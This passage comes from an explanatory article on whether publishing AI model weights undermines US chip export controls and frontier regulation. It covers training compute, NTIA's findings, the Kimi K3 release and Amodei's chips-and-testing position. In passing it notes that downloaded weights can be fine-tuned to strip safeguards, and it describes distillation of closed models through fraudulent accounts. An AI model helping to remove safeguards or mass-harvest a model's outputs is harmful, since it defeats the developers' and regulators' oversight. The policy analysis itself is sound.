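# Open-weight AI models as a way around export controls and frontier regulation

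## Model weights, training compute and the controls on chips

An open-weight AI model has weights, the numbers set during training, that its developer publishes. Anyone can download them and, with enough hardware, run the model, alter it and pass it on. Governments try to control advanced AI at earlier stages. Export controls, chiefly American ones, limit who can buy the chips that train the largest models. Frontier rules, which the European Union and some American states have adopted, place duties on developers who train models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models publicly available at a given date.

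Many people argue that open release defeats both export controls and frontier regulation, because anyone who downloads a model gets the result of the training without needing the chips, and often without falling under the rules. Some opponents of this view answer that governments should control chips and test models but leave published weights alone. Others argue that open release strengthens the country whose firms release the models. The dispute depends largely on how developers make a model and what a downloader receives.

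### From chips to a downloadable file

In November 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, published six models. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the institute made them. The largest model is a convenient example to follow from start to finish.

Training began on servers that each hold eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. The work is a single calculation spread over many chips that must constantly exchange results, so the team gave each chip its own fast network link. At the start, the model was a list of about 379 billion numbers with no useful content.

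Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, set the values of those numbers. The training program fed the model text broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), had it predict each next token, and adjusted the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. The team ran 450,000 of these steps, each covering about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion. It saved a copy of the weights roughly every 250 steps so that it could go back if training went wrong. It then trained the model the same way on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with much longer documents. The result was a base model, which has most of the finished model's knowledge and language ability but little training in carrying out a user's tasks.

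Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The K2-Horizon model uses only about 24 billion of its 379 billion weights to process each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token, which puts the main pretraining run at roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. A single H200 running continuously at its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second would need nearly seventy years. Training therefore depends heavily on access to large numbers of advanced chips, which is why a government might hope to slow a rival's AI by withholding them.

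Post-training covers everything done to the base model after pretraining. The K2 team made five copies of the base model and used reinforcement learning to train each in a different field, including web search, office work and scientific reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The team then merged the five copies into one model, which took minutes, and fine-tuned it on worked demonstrations totalling 330 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of the number used in pretraining. Post-training took 13.3 days in all.

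The trained model was a set of files totalling 758 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. The files fit on an ordinary external drive. The team put them on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. During inference, the weights must fit in the chips' memory. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the full-size version needs at least six of them. One eight-chip server can therefore serve a modest number of users, and compressed versions need less memory. The smallest of the six models, at 2.2 gigabytes, is meant for phones.

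### Open-weight, open-source and closed

People often call any downloadable model "open-source", but the K2 team uses the term more strictly. Along with the weights of K2-Horizon, it released the pretraining data, the training logs, the code and hundreds of intermediate copies of the model, so that others could in principle repeat the work. Most developers of downloadable models release far less and keep their training data private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 models, some engineering code and a long technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). It did not release the training data, which came to 33 trillion tokens for the larger model. DeepSeek-V4 is therefore open-weight in the sense used here, while K2-Horizon is both open-weight and open-source.

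The weights matter most for the chip controls because they let people use or adapt a model without repeating its pretraining. The data and code matter more to a group that wants to learn how to train the next model.

A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse and cut off an account. But a rival can still collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, a method known as distillation.

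*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes what changes when a developer releases a model's weights. Users can fine-tune the model on their own data for far less money and computing power than training one from scratch, and they can use the same technique to strip out its safeguards. They can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see what they do. The developer also can't take the weights back. If a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes the file, anyone who already has it can still share it. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that could be told to remove the file.

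NTIA also pointed out that openness comes in degrees. A developer may share weights only with vetted researchers, release them in stages, or publish a base model and sell a closed product built on it. Some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses, though these are hard to enforce against unknown users who have a copy of the weights.

### What the chip controls try to do

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US chip controls and issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The rules required licences for the most powerful chips, for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and for the equipment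 China would need to make advanced chips itself. They also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the department's register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

In 2022, one test for restricting a chip was how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped that test and restricted any chip that exceeded either a limit on total performance or a new limit on performance for its size. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also announced a licence requirement for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were to be delivered. BIS only asked for public comment on how to treat firms that rent out computing power over the internet.

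In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its last major control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the whole world into tiers for chip licensing and, for the first time, controlled the export of some model weights. It never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule because it thought the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with other countries, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

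The withdrawal of the diffusion rule left older restrictions on China in place. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies with a headquarters or parent company in China, because that requirement predated the rule.

By then the administration had loosened the controls in one respect. Since 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell the H200 and similar or weaker chips to buyers in China. Sellers must meet demanding conditions, including testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what they ship to customers in the United States. The presumption of refusal still applies to a Chinese company's operations abroad, so the same firm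 may have a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore.

In November 2026 policy became more restrictive again, with a rule aimed at Chinese firms that rent American chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule formally deleted most of the diffusion rule, including its control on weights. The law firm describes the aim of the controls since 2022 as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get to develop and deploy frontier models. A country short of chips has trouble running models at scale as well as training them.

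The effect of the controls depends on what Washington does next. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences for China, would double the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Under a more commercial policy, which let Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, the advantage would shrink from a peak of sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold or threefold by 2030. These are scenarios, and the estimates for later years are uncertain. Even under strict enforcement, the 2030 figure ranges from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending on how many chips China makes itself.

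Frontier rules also rely on training compute, through compute thresholds. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or rule applies to a model or its developer. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

### Who publishes strong weights

In July 2024, NTIA listed Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as developers that had released weights. Most are American and none is Chinese. Meta's Llama models were the best known, and the American debate in those years was mostly about whether firms like Meta should be free to keep publishing weights.

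Since 2025 the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) have taken the lead in open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 series is unrelated to K2-Horizon. DeepSeek chose Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 as leading open models to compare with V4.

Researchers' choices have moved the same way. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the model families that appear in research papers. Among papers that rely on a single family, 22.0% use Qwen, 8.6% Llama and 3.0% DeepSeek, and Chinese families make up 60.5% of all open-weight use. Popularity among researchers is an imperfect guide to a model's strength, because university groups tend to want models small enough for their own machines, and Qwen comes in many small sizes. This probably explains some of DeepSeek's low share. Qwen has also influenced other developers' models, as when the K2 team in Abu Dhabi copied the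 basic dimensions of three of its smaller models from Qwen3.

American companies still release open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which came out in August 2025. But Gemma and GPT-OSS together appear in fewer than 3% of the single-family papers.

### Two different bypasses

Debates about open weights often run together two quite separate ways around the rules.

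Open weights offer a way around chip controls because a rival state can obtain a model that it lacked the chips to train. A government institute in Belarus, a country under a US arms embargo, cannot import H200s from the United States without a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. But the institute's staff can copy the 758 gigabytes of weights for K2-Horizon, which another group trained on H200s. The developer need not be American, as long as it had the chips and chose to publish the weights.

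The other is a way around frontier rules. People and firms in a place with strict rules use a model developed where those rules don't apply. A software company in California or Germany that builds its product on Qwen depends on a developer in Hangzhou, which local regulators can supervise far less easily than a domestic one. Avoiding a rule by using a model, developer or country that the rule does not cover is called regulatory arbitrage. The user may not intend to avoid any rule and may simply have picked a good model that is free to download.

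A state that wants to use AI throughout its army and industries must run the model for many users at once, which takes many chips, so chip controls may still hold it back after it has the weights. A criminal group that wants help with fraud or hacking may need only one rented server. How much a rival state gains also depends on whether the released model is better than what its own laboratories can build. This is less obvious for China, home of the strongest open-weight developers, than it was when Llama led the field.

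The remedies differ too. If Washington barred American firms from publishing the weights of strong models, rival states would lose one source of models, but a company in California could still download Qwen or DeepSeek. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would apply to that company but would not affect the institute in Belarus.

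## The argument that releasing weights gives away controlled compute

The claim that open weights defeat chip controls rests on an argument of five steps.

1. Export controls ration training compute. By withholding the best chips, the United States makes a large training run slower and more expensive for a rival.
2. Training turns compute into weights. When the run ends, whatever the chips contributed to the model is in the file.
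3. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can call the copies back.
4. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the model's capability without the chips that trained it.
5. So a developer that publishes a model's weights undoes the control for that model.

Few people dispute step 3, and the experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepted it too.

Step 5 covers only one finished model. A laboratory that downloads it still lacks the chips to train the next one, so the controls fail altogether only if developers keep publishing models good enough to matter. The argument also depends on the downloader being unable to train an equally good model with the chips it already had. Step 4 leaves out the chips that the downloader needs to run the model.

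### Embodied compute and a worked example

Embodied compute is the compute used to train a model, viewed as something that anyone who obtains the weights also receives. The term is similar to "embodied energy", which engineers use for the energy that went into making something, such as a steel beam.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good historical case because Meta published its training figures. Training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.84 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) on Nvidia H100s. Meta used about 16,000 of these chips, so each ran for roughly 1,930 hours, or 80 days.

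Each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, around 35% of the H100's peak speed. Chips in a large cluster always lose time waiting for data and for one another.

In the first half of 2024, a Chinese company could not legally buy H100s, but it could buy the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the American limits of October 2023. The H20's peak speed in the same kind of arithmetic is about 1.48 × 10^14 operations a second, and the H100's is 6.7 times higher. If the company trained the same model on 16,000 H20s, also at 35% of peak speed, it would need about 206 million GPU-hours, and the run would last nearly eighteen months. To finish in 80 days, it would need about 107,000 H20s.

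The assumption about the share of peak speed matters most, and it probably makes the H20 look too slow. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and equally fast links to neighbouring chips, so it would spend less of its time waiting. At half its peak speed, the run would take about a year. Even at full peak speed, which no real cluster reaches, it would take six months. But a cluster of 107,000 chips would break down more often than one of 16,000. The calculation also leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments, which would take longer on slower chips.

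The choice of chip changes the result even more. The H800, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023, had slower links between chips but matched the H100's arithmetic speed. A company that had stockpiled 16,000 of them might have needed little more than Meta's 80 days. The H200, which BIS now considers licensing for China case by case, also matches the H100's peak speed.

By comparison, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection can download in under two hours. An organization with no advanced chips, like the institute in Belarus, would get a model it could never have trained. A company with only H20s would save months or more, and one with plenty of H800s would save mainly money and effort.

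Embodied compute is an imperfect measure of what a downloader receives. The holder of the weights can't use the 3.8 × 10^25 operations for anything else, such as training a model with a different design. The figure also ignores the quality of the training data and the developer's skill, both of which affect how good the model is. A coalition that included the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, made a related objection in its *Coalition Letter*, urging the US government to find measures of risk that did not depend solely on computing power.

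Still, tests at release can miss abilities that users later draw out of a model by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or prompting it to reason step by step. The amount of training compute is known from the start, and anyone who downloads the model keeps benefiting from that compute as these improvements are made.

### Who has made the argument

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford made an early link between open weights and the chip controls in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022, revised for a conference in 2023). In the conference version, they accepted that export controls might limit pretraining, but pointed out that the controls did not necessarily stop anyone from running a model, or adapting it on a small scale, once the weights were available.

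They went further and argued that people could run or adapt even the largest models on ordinary hardware, citing a project that ran a version of Meta's LLaMA on a MacBook Pro. This was a fair point about the LLaMA models of early 2023, but it is much less true of a 758-gigabyte model like K2-Horizon.

They proposed training models to resist harmful adaptation. In a small experiment with an older type of language model, they largely prevented retraining it to identify people's gender, while keeping it useful for identifying their professions. If such a method worked on large models, a downloader would get only part of the capability, which would weaken step 4. But it could block only tasks that the developer had thought of in advance, and a rival state may want the model for its general ability.

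In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued for regulating the most capable models. Its more than twenty contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One of the three problems it described was proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars but using one cost vastly less, so far more people could afford to misuse such a model than to make one. If a developer published a model with dangerous abilities, those abilities could quickly reach criminals and "adversary governments" that no regulator could control.

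Their best example was LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites. The following month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT.

Anderljung and colleagues were mainly concerned with public safety and called open release an important public good for most models. For frontier models with potentially dangerous abilities, they suggested that developers might hold back the weights until they could show that release was safe. Their reasoning supplies steps 2 to 4, but the full argument also requires the premise that a government is trying to ration compute.

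In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that widely available weights "effectively circumvent" chip export controls, because Chinese laboratories could download models that the controls might prevent them from training or make too expensive to train. He was answering a public inquiry that NTIA opened in February 2024. He also pointed out that BIS had cited advanced general-purpose models as part of its reason for tightening the chip rules in 2023, so he thought publishing such a model put the purpose of the controls at risk.

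Withers argued that open release did not favour the United States over its rivals, since everyone could use the weights, and that countries with weaker models gained the most. The one advantage he saw for Washington was that rivals might come to rely on American models and neglect their own. He thought that while the American lead lasted, the government might encourage the spread of models at or slightly above the Chinese level and discourage the release of the best ones. His advice depended on a lead in open-weight models that American developers have since lost.

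### What NTIA concluded in 2024

NTIA accepted most of the argument in its July 2024 report. In the chapter *Geopolitical Considerations*, it wrote that open weights could let "countries of concern", the US government's term for rival states such as China, avoid American policies that limit their computing power. These countries would not need to invest as much in chips to get similarly capable models.

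The chapter describes several ways this could happen. A company that starts from a downloaded model can spend what it saves on improving and marketing its products, and a government that would have subsidised training can fund other technologies instead. Engineers can study a published model's design and use what they learn to train their own. Armed forces can run a model on their own machines, even where network connections are poor, and try it on tasks such as recognising targets or simulating combat.

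These were reasons to expect harm, and NTIA had little evidence of how much harm there would be. It admitted that the marginal risk to military and intelligence research "is unknown", and so is the amount by which American open models help rival countries develop AI. Marginal risk here means the risk that published weights add to what would exist without them. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

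- It is greater with published weights than with a closed model.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

All three conditions are hard to establish for a rival state. OpenAI had told NTIA that hackers linked to foreign governments were using its closed models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, until it and Microsoft cut them off. Closed models therefore carried some of the same risk, although the developer could detect the hackers and stop them. The last condition matters most for the chip controls. If a rival can already download a model of equal quality, a new release gives it little extra usable embodied compute.

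NTIA considered restricting the publication of weights, as well as leaving developers alone or encouraging openness, but it recommended monitoring the models. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. NTIA also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

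This plan has a timing problem, which NTIA partly recognised. Officials can act effectively only before a capability appears in published weights, but the best evidence of harm may come after release. NTIA also said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded that the ENFORCE Act was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The bill could in effect have barred American developers from publishing weights.

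The Biden administration applied the same reasoning to closed models in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that it covered only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B would have been exempt on either ground, because Meta had published the weights and had used less than half that much compute.

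*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called open release an "escape hatch" in the rule. A developer in a country with limited access to American chips could free its model from American control by publishing it. The rule thus gave developers a reason to release models openly, which, according to the five-step argument, undid the chip controls. The rule's withdrawal that May removed this incentive before it could have much effect.

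### A free model from outside the rules

A second form of the argument concerns regulatory arbitrage around frontier rules rather than chips. If users can switch to a free foreign model that is nearly as good as the restricted ones, the rules burden the developers that obey them without keeping the capability from anyone.

Henderson and colleagues had already written that restricting access works only if everyone able to train a comparable model agrees to do it, since malicious users can turn to any equally capable open model. NTIA likewise warned that American limits on weights could drive investment and talent abroad, and that the risks would remain if other countries did not adopt similar limits.

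In 2024 this was mostly a worry about the future, because American developers published the best-known open models. It became a current political argument in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also cost about 40% less.

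David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, used the result to attack proposals for federal approval of new models. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules", he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Axios pointed out that American regulators could not directly control Moonshot's release.

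For a few weeks that summer, by contrast, the Commerce Department had required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its closed models Mythos and Fable to any foreign person anywhere, as *Sovereign by necessity* describes. In August the administration completed a voluntary review system for new models, which apparently does not cover open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

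Kimi K3 is good evidence that a foreign open-weight developer can compete with restricted American products. It is weaker evidence that regulation caused the American lead to shrink, since Anthropic's approval system was only a proposal when Moonshot trained the model. Blind coding tests also do not show whether Kimi K3 matched the American models in the abilities that safety rules are mainly about, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If it did not, testing the American models could still prevent some harm.

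The two forms of the argument can lead to opposite policies. People worried about chip controls tend to want restrictions on publishing weights, while Sacks wanted fewer rules for American developers.

### The steps that opponents deny

People who support chip controls and model testing, but not restrictions on weights, mostly reject step 4 because a state still needs chips to run the model at scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", SiliconANGLE reported. He would control exports of chips for inference as well as training, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. He also proposes the tests as a way to deal with foreign models, but they would have to apply to developers like Moonshot to work.

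People who think open release strengthens the releasing country usually accept that the downloader gets something valuable. But they deny that step 5 is a loss for the releasing country, because foreign users who build on its models may also adopt its standards and tools. Some also doubt how much step 1 achieves. A 2026 article in Just Security accepts that export controls may buy time, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI when developers around the world share and adapt one another's models.

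## The argument for guarding chips and testing models instead of restricting weights

Dario Amodei thinks that banning open-weight models is the wrong policy, though he accepts that nobody can recall published weights and that open models are harder to police than closed ones. He gave his reasons in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. At the time, American officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic had not signed a letter defending open weights that dozens of technology firms had signed, and some people accused it of wanting a ban. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one.

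### Two dangers and a secret model

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He regards the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable of these governments, though not the only one that worries him. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explains why he thinks such power could last. A dictator today needs many people to carry out orders, and some of them will refuse, whereas AI systems might not. Each generation of AI can also help design the next, so a country that takes the lead may become very hard to catch.

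He argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to the People's Liberation Army for drones and to the security ministry for surveillance. Rules about open weights would have no effect on it, because nobody outside could download it and no American company would use it. The state could train it only if it had enough chips.

Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). One option was to bar public release, which would cut off foreign users without affecting the Chinese state's access.

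The secret-model argument shows that a rival can become dangerous without publishing anything, but open release could still be harmful, because a state could build its secret model from weights that someone else has published.

Amodei also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks openness does matter here, because developers can't monitor how people use published weights. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using the models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and criminals would ignore the ban and download the weights anyway.

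This is a good argument against banning business use, but it has much less bearing on whether American developers should publish dangerous models. Amodei would settle that question by testing the models.

### Chips, distillation and tests

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. China can make relatively few advanced chips, so he concludes that it can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

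DeepSeek's cheap, capable models seemed to challenge this view in January 2025. Amodei answered in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that when training becomes more efficient, companies use the savings to train better models and keep spending more. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He thought the controls therefore didn't have to stop every shipment, because smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

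He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation. Distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so a Chinese laboratory can use it to build a better model than its own chips would normally allow. Amodei calls this a partial evasion of the chip controls. He thinks it can bring China within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported that Moonshot denied a later White House allegation that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3.

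Finally, Amodei would require developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests should show whether openness adds to the risk, and he objected to the industry letter because it assumed that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population would take years at best. In his January essay, he was more hopeful about hacking because he thought defenders had some chance of keeping up.

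The tests would do nothing about a secret military model, because the army that owned it wouldn't submit it. They would also miss the models that Moonshot publishes from Beijing, unless China took part. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, which threaten it too. Without an agreement, chip controls would be his main protection against a dangerous Chinese open model, and they could only make training one slower and harder.

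### Support from people who don't sell AI models

Several export-control specialists who have no AI products to protect share much of this position. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, expected China to match American models that year but thought the controls were still worth keeping. He compared compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many of them or try out many new designs. He estimated that the United States had roughly ten times China's total computing power, which would let it use far more AI across its economy.

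Heim's reasoning supports the controls but weakens Amodei's case for how they would stop a secret model. A country short of chips can still concentrate those it has on one high-priority project, such as a secret military model. The controls would limit how many copies of the model the army could run and how many experiments its engineers could try first. Heim did think single training runs might become harder for China as they grew. He estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips could take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, along with more power and more complicated engineering.

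David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official who worked on technology and Asia policy, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that compute was China's main chokepoint. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of its total compute. If that estimate is about right, Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips, but smugglers have also evaded the controls on a large scale.

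Feith asked Congress to pass bills on chip sales, chipmaking tools, smuggling, remote rental of chips and distillation. None of his recommendations would restrict published weights, but he also didn't ask for mandatory safety tests. He described export controls as compatible with light regulation at home. His testimony supports Amodei only on chips and distillation.

In Froman and McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives another reason to concentrate on chips. He argues that the United States probably can't stop distillation completely, but distillation replaces only part of the training process, so the United States can make the rest as hard as possible by cutting Chinese companies off from American computing power.

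But McGuire disagrees with Amodei about business use. He would bar American companies from dealing with Chinese AI developers and stop American cloud providers from hosting their models. His rule is based on where a model comes from, so it would cover closed Chinese models but not American open-weight ones. He worries that Chinese models will write much of the code that American businesses use and may put security flaws in it. Amodei's point that attackers are rarely legitimate businesses doesn't address this worry, because in McGuire's example the business is the victim.

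*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, takes a middle position. The author wants tighter chip controls and public testing of Chinese models, and warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Limits on hosting could follow if the test results justified them. Slow publication is one obstacle. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months.

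Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring models of any origin to pass safety assessments before entering the market. American tests could then have some influence on a company like Moonshot, if it wants American customers, but they wouldn't affect someone who downloads the model and runs it privately.

### Why distillation and not free base models

Amodei objects to distillation partly because it gives a laboratory the benefit of compute that it doesn't have. A laboratory that downloads a base model and does only the post-training benefits in the same way. Amodei came close to making this point in 2025, when he wrote that producing DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model from its V3 model was "probably very cheap". DeepSeek had paid to train V3, but it had published the weights, so other laboratories could start from V3 too. He added that the low cost was temporary,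 because developers would soon spend far more on reinforcement learning.

One possible reason Amodei wants to stop distillation but not the release of base models is that a downloaded model helps a rival only up to a point. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who have a model's weights can use the model but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. But Amodei says that distillation doesn't let China overtake the United States either, and he still wants to prevent it.

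A clearer difference is that distillers who use fraudulent accounts break the developer's terms, while a company that publishes a base model chooses to give it away. The government can therefore punish these distillers without limiting what anyone may publish. But the developer's consent doesn't affect how much compute a rival saves.

The best answer is that distillation and downloading weights currently give access to different models. Distillation lets Chinese laboratories learn from closed American models at the frontier. The strongest published weights are already Chinese, so Moonshot would gain little by downloading a weaker American base model. Kimi K3 may illustrate the difference. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that it was somewhat distilled and that its post-training was closer to the frontier than its pretraining. One would expect this if Moonshot could learn from American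 models' answers but had to pretrain with the chips it could get.

Belarus has no comparable laboratory, so it would gain more from a free model. But downloading one wouldn't put it ahead of the United States, the outcome Amodei fears most.

This answer would fail if an American company published the base model behind one of its best systems. A Chinese laboratory could skip the most expensive part of pretraining, and Amodei's three measures might not prevent it. Chip controls don't apply to a download, and the laboratory wouldn't need to distil anything. The safety tests would cover only dangerous abilities, so a model could pass them and still save a rival a great deal of compute. Defenders of Amodei's position have to argue that this loss would be small, or add a check on releases that goes beyond safety.

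### The charge of commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with good free models, and it has a lot of money at stake. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026 and that it was preparing to go public.

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" since October 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He means that Anthropic frightens officials into writing rules that suit it. In July 2026 he wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He also called Anthropic hypocritical for claiming the right to train on other people's work without permission while forbidding others to train on its models' answers. Other critics pointed to the $1.5 billion it paid to settle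 a lawsuit over pirated books.

Amodei conceded in his July statement that a ban on business use would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had "never been my goal". He returned to the subject in August in a post on X, which Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it supports exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but thought open models only partly solved the problem because they still need compute. Sacks answered that a regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China.

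The reply is convincing about the ban, because Amodei opposed it even though it would have helped Anthropic directly. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, yet both signed the industry letter, so commercial interest alone doesn't predict what a company will say. Sacks is an AI investor himself. The case for chip controls doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, since Heim and Feith make it too.

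Amodei's other proposals are harder to separate from Anthropic's interests. Action against distillation would protect its main product. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that advocates of open models fear such action could also restrict models that developers built independently. Exemptions for small firms would help startups, but not a company whose open model is good enough to rival Claude.

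Mandatory testing could favour closed models even if every developer faced the same test, because a closed developer can still limit dangerous uses of its model after release and an open-weight developer can't. Alexander found Amodei's support for open models without dangerous capabilities ambiguous for this reason. He wrote that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so the condition might soon exclude the best of them. Amodei says that testing should determine whether developers can reduce the risks of open models, and he points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on making them safer. If those methods don't work, a testing rule strict enough to stop dangerous models could keep the strongest open-weight models from being published.

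## The argument that open release serves the country that releases

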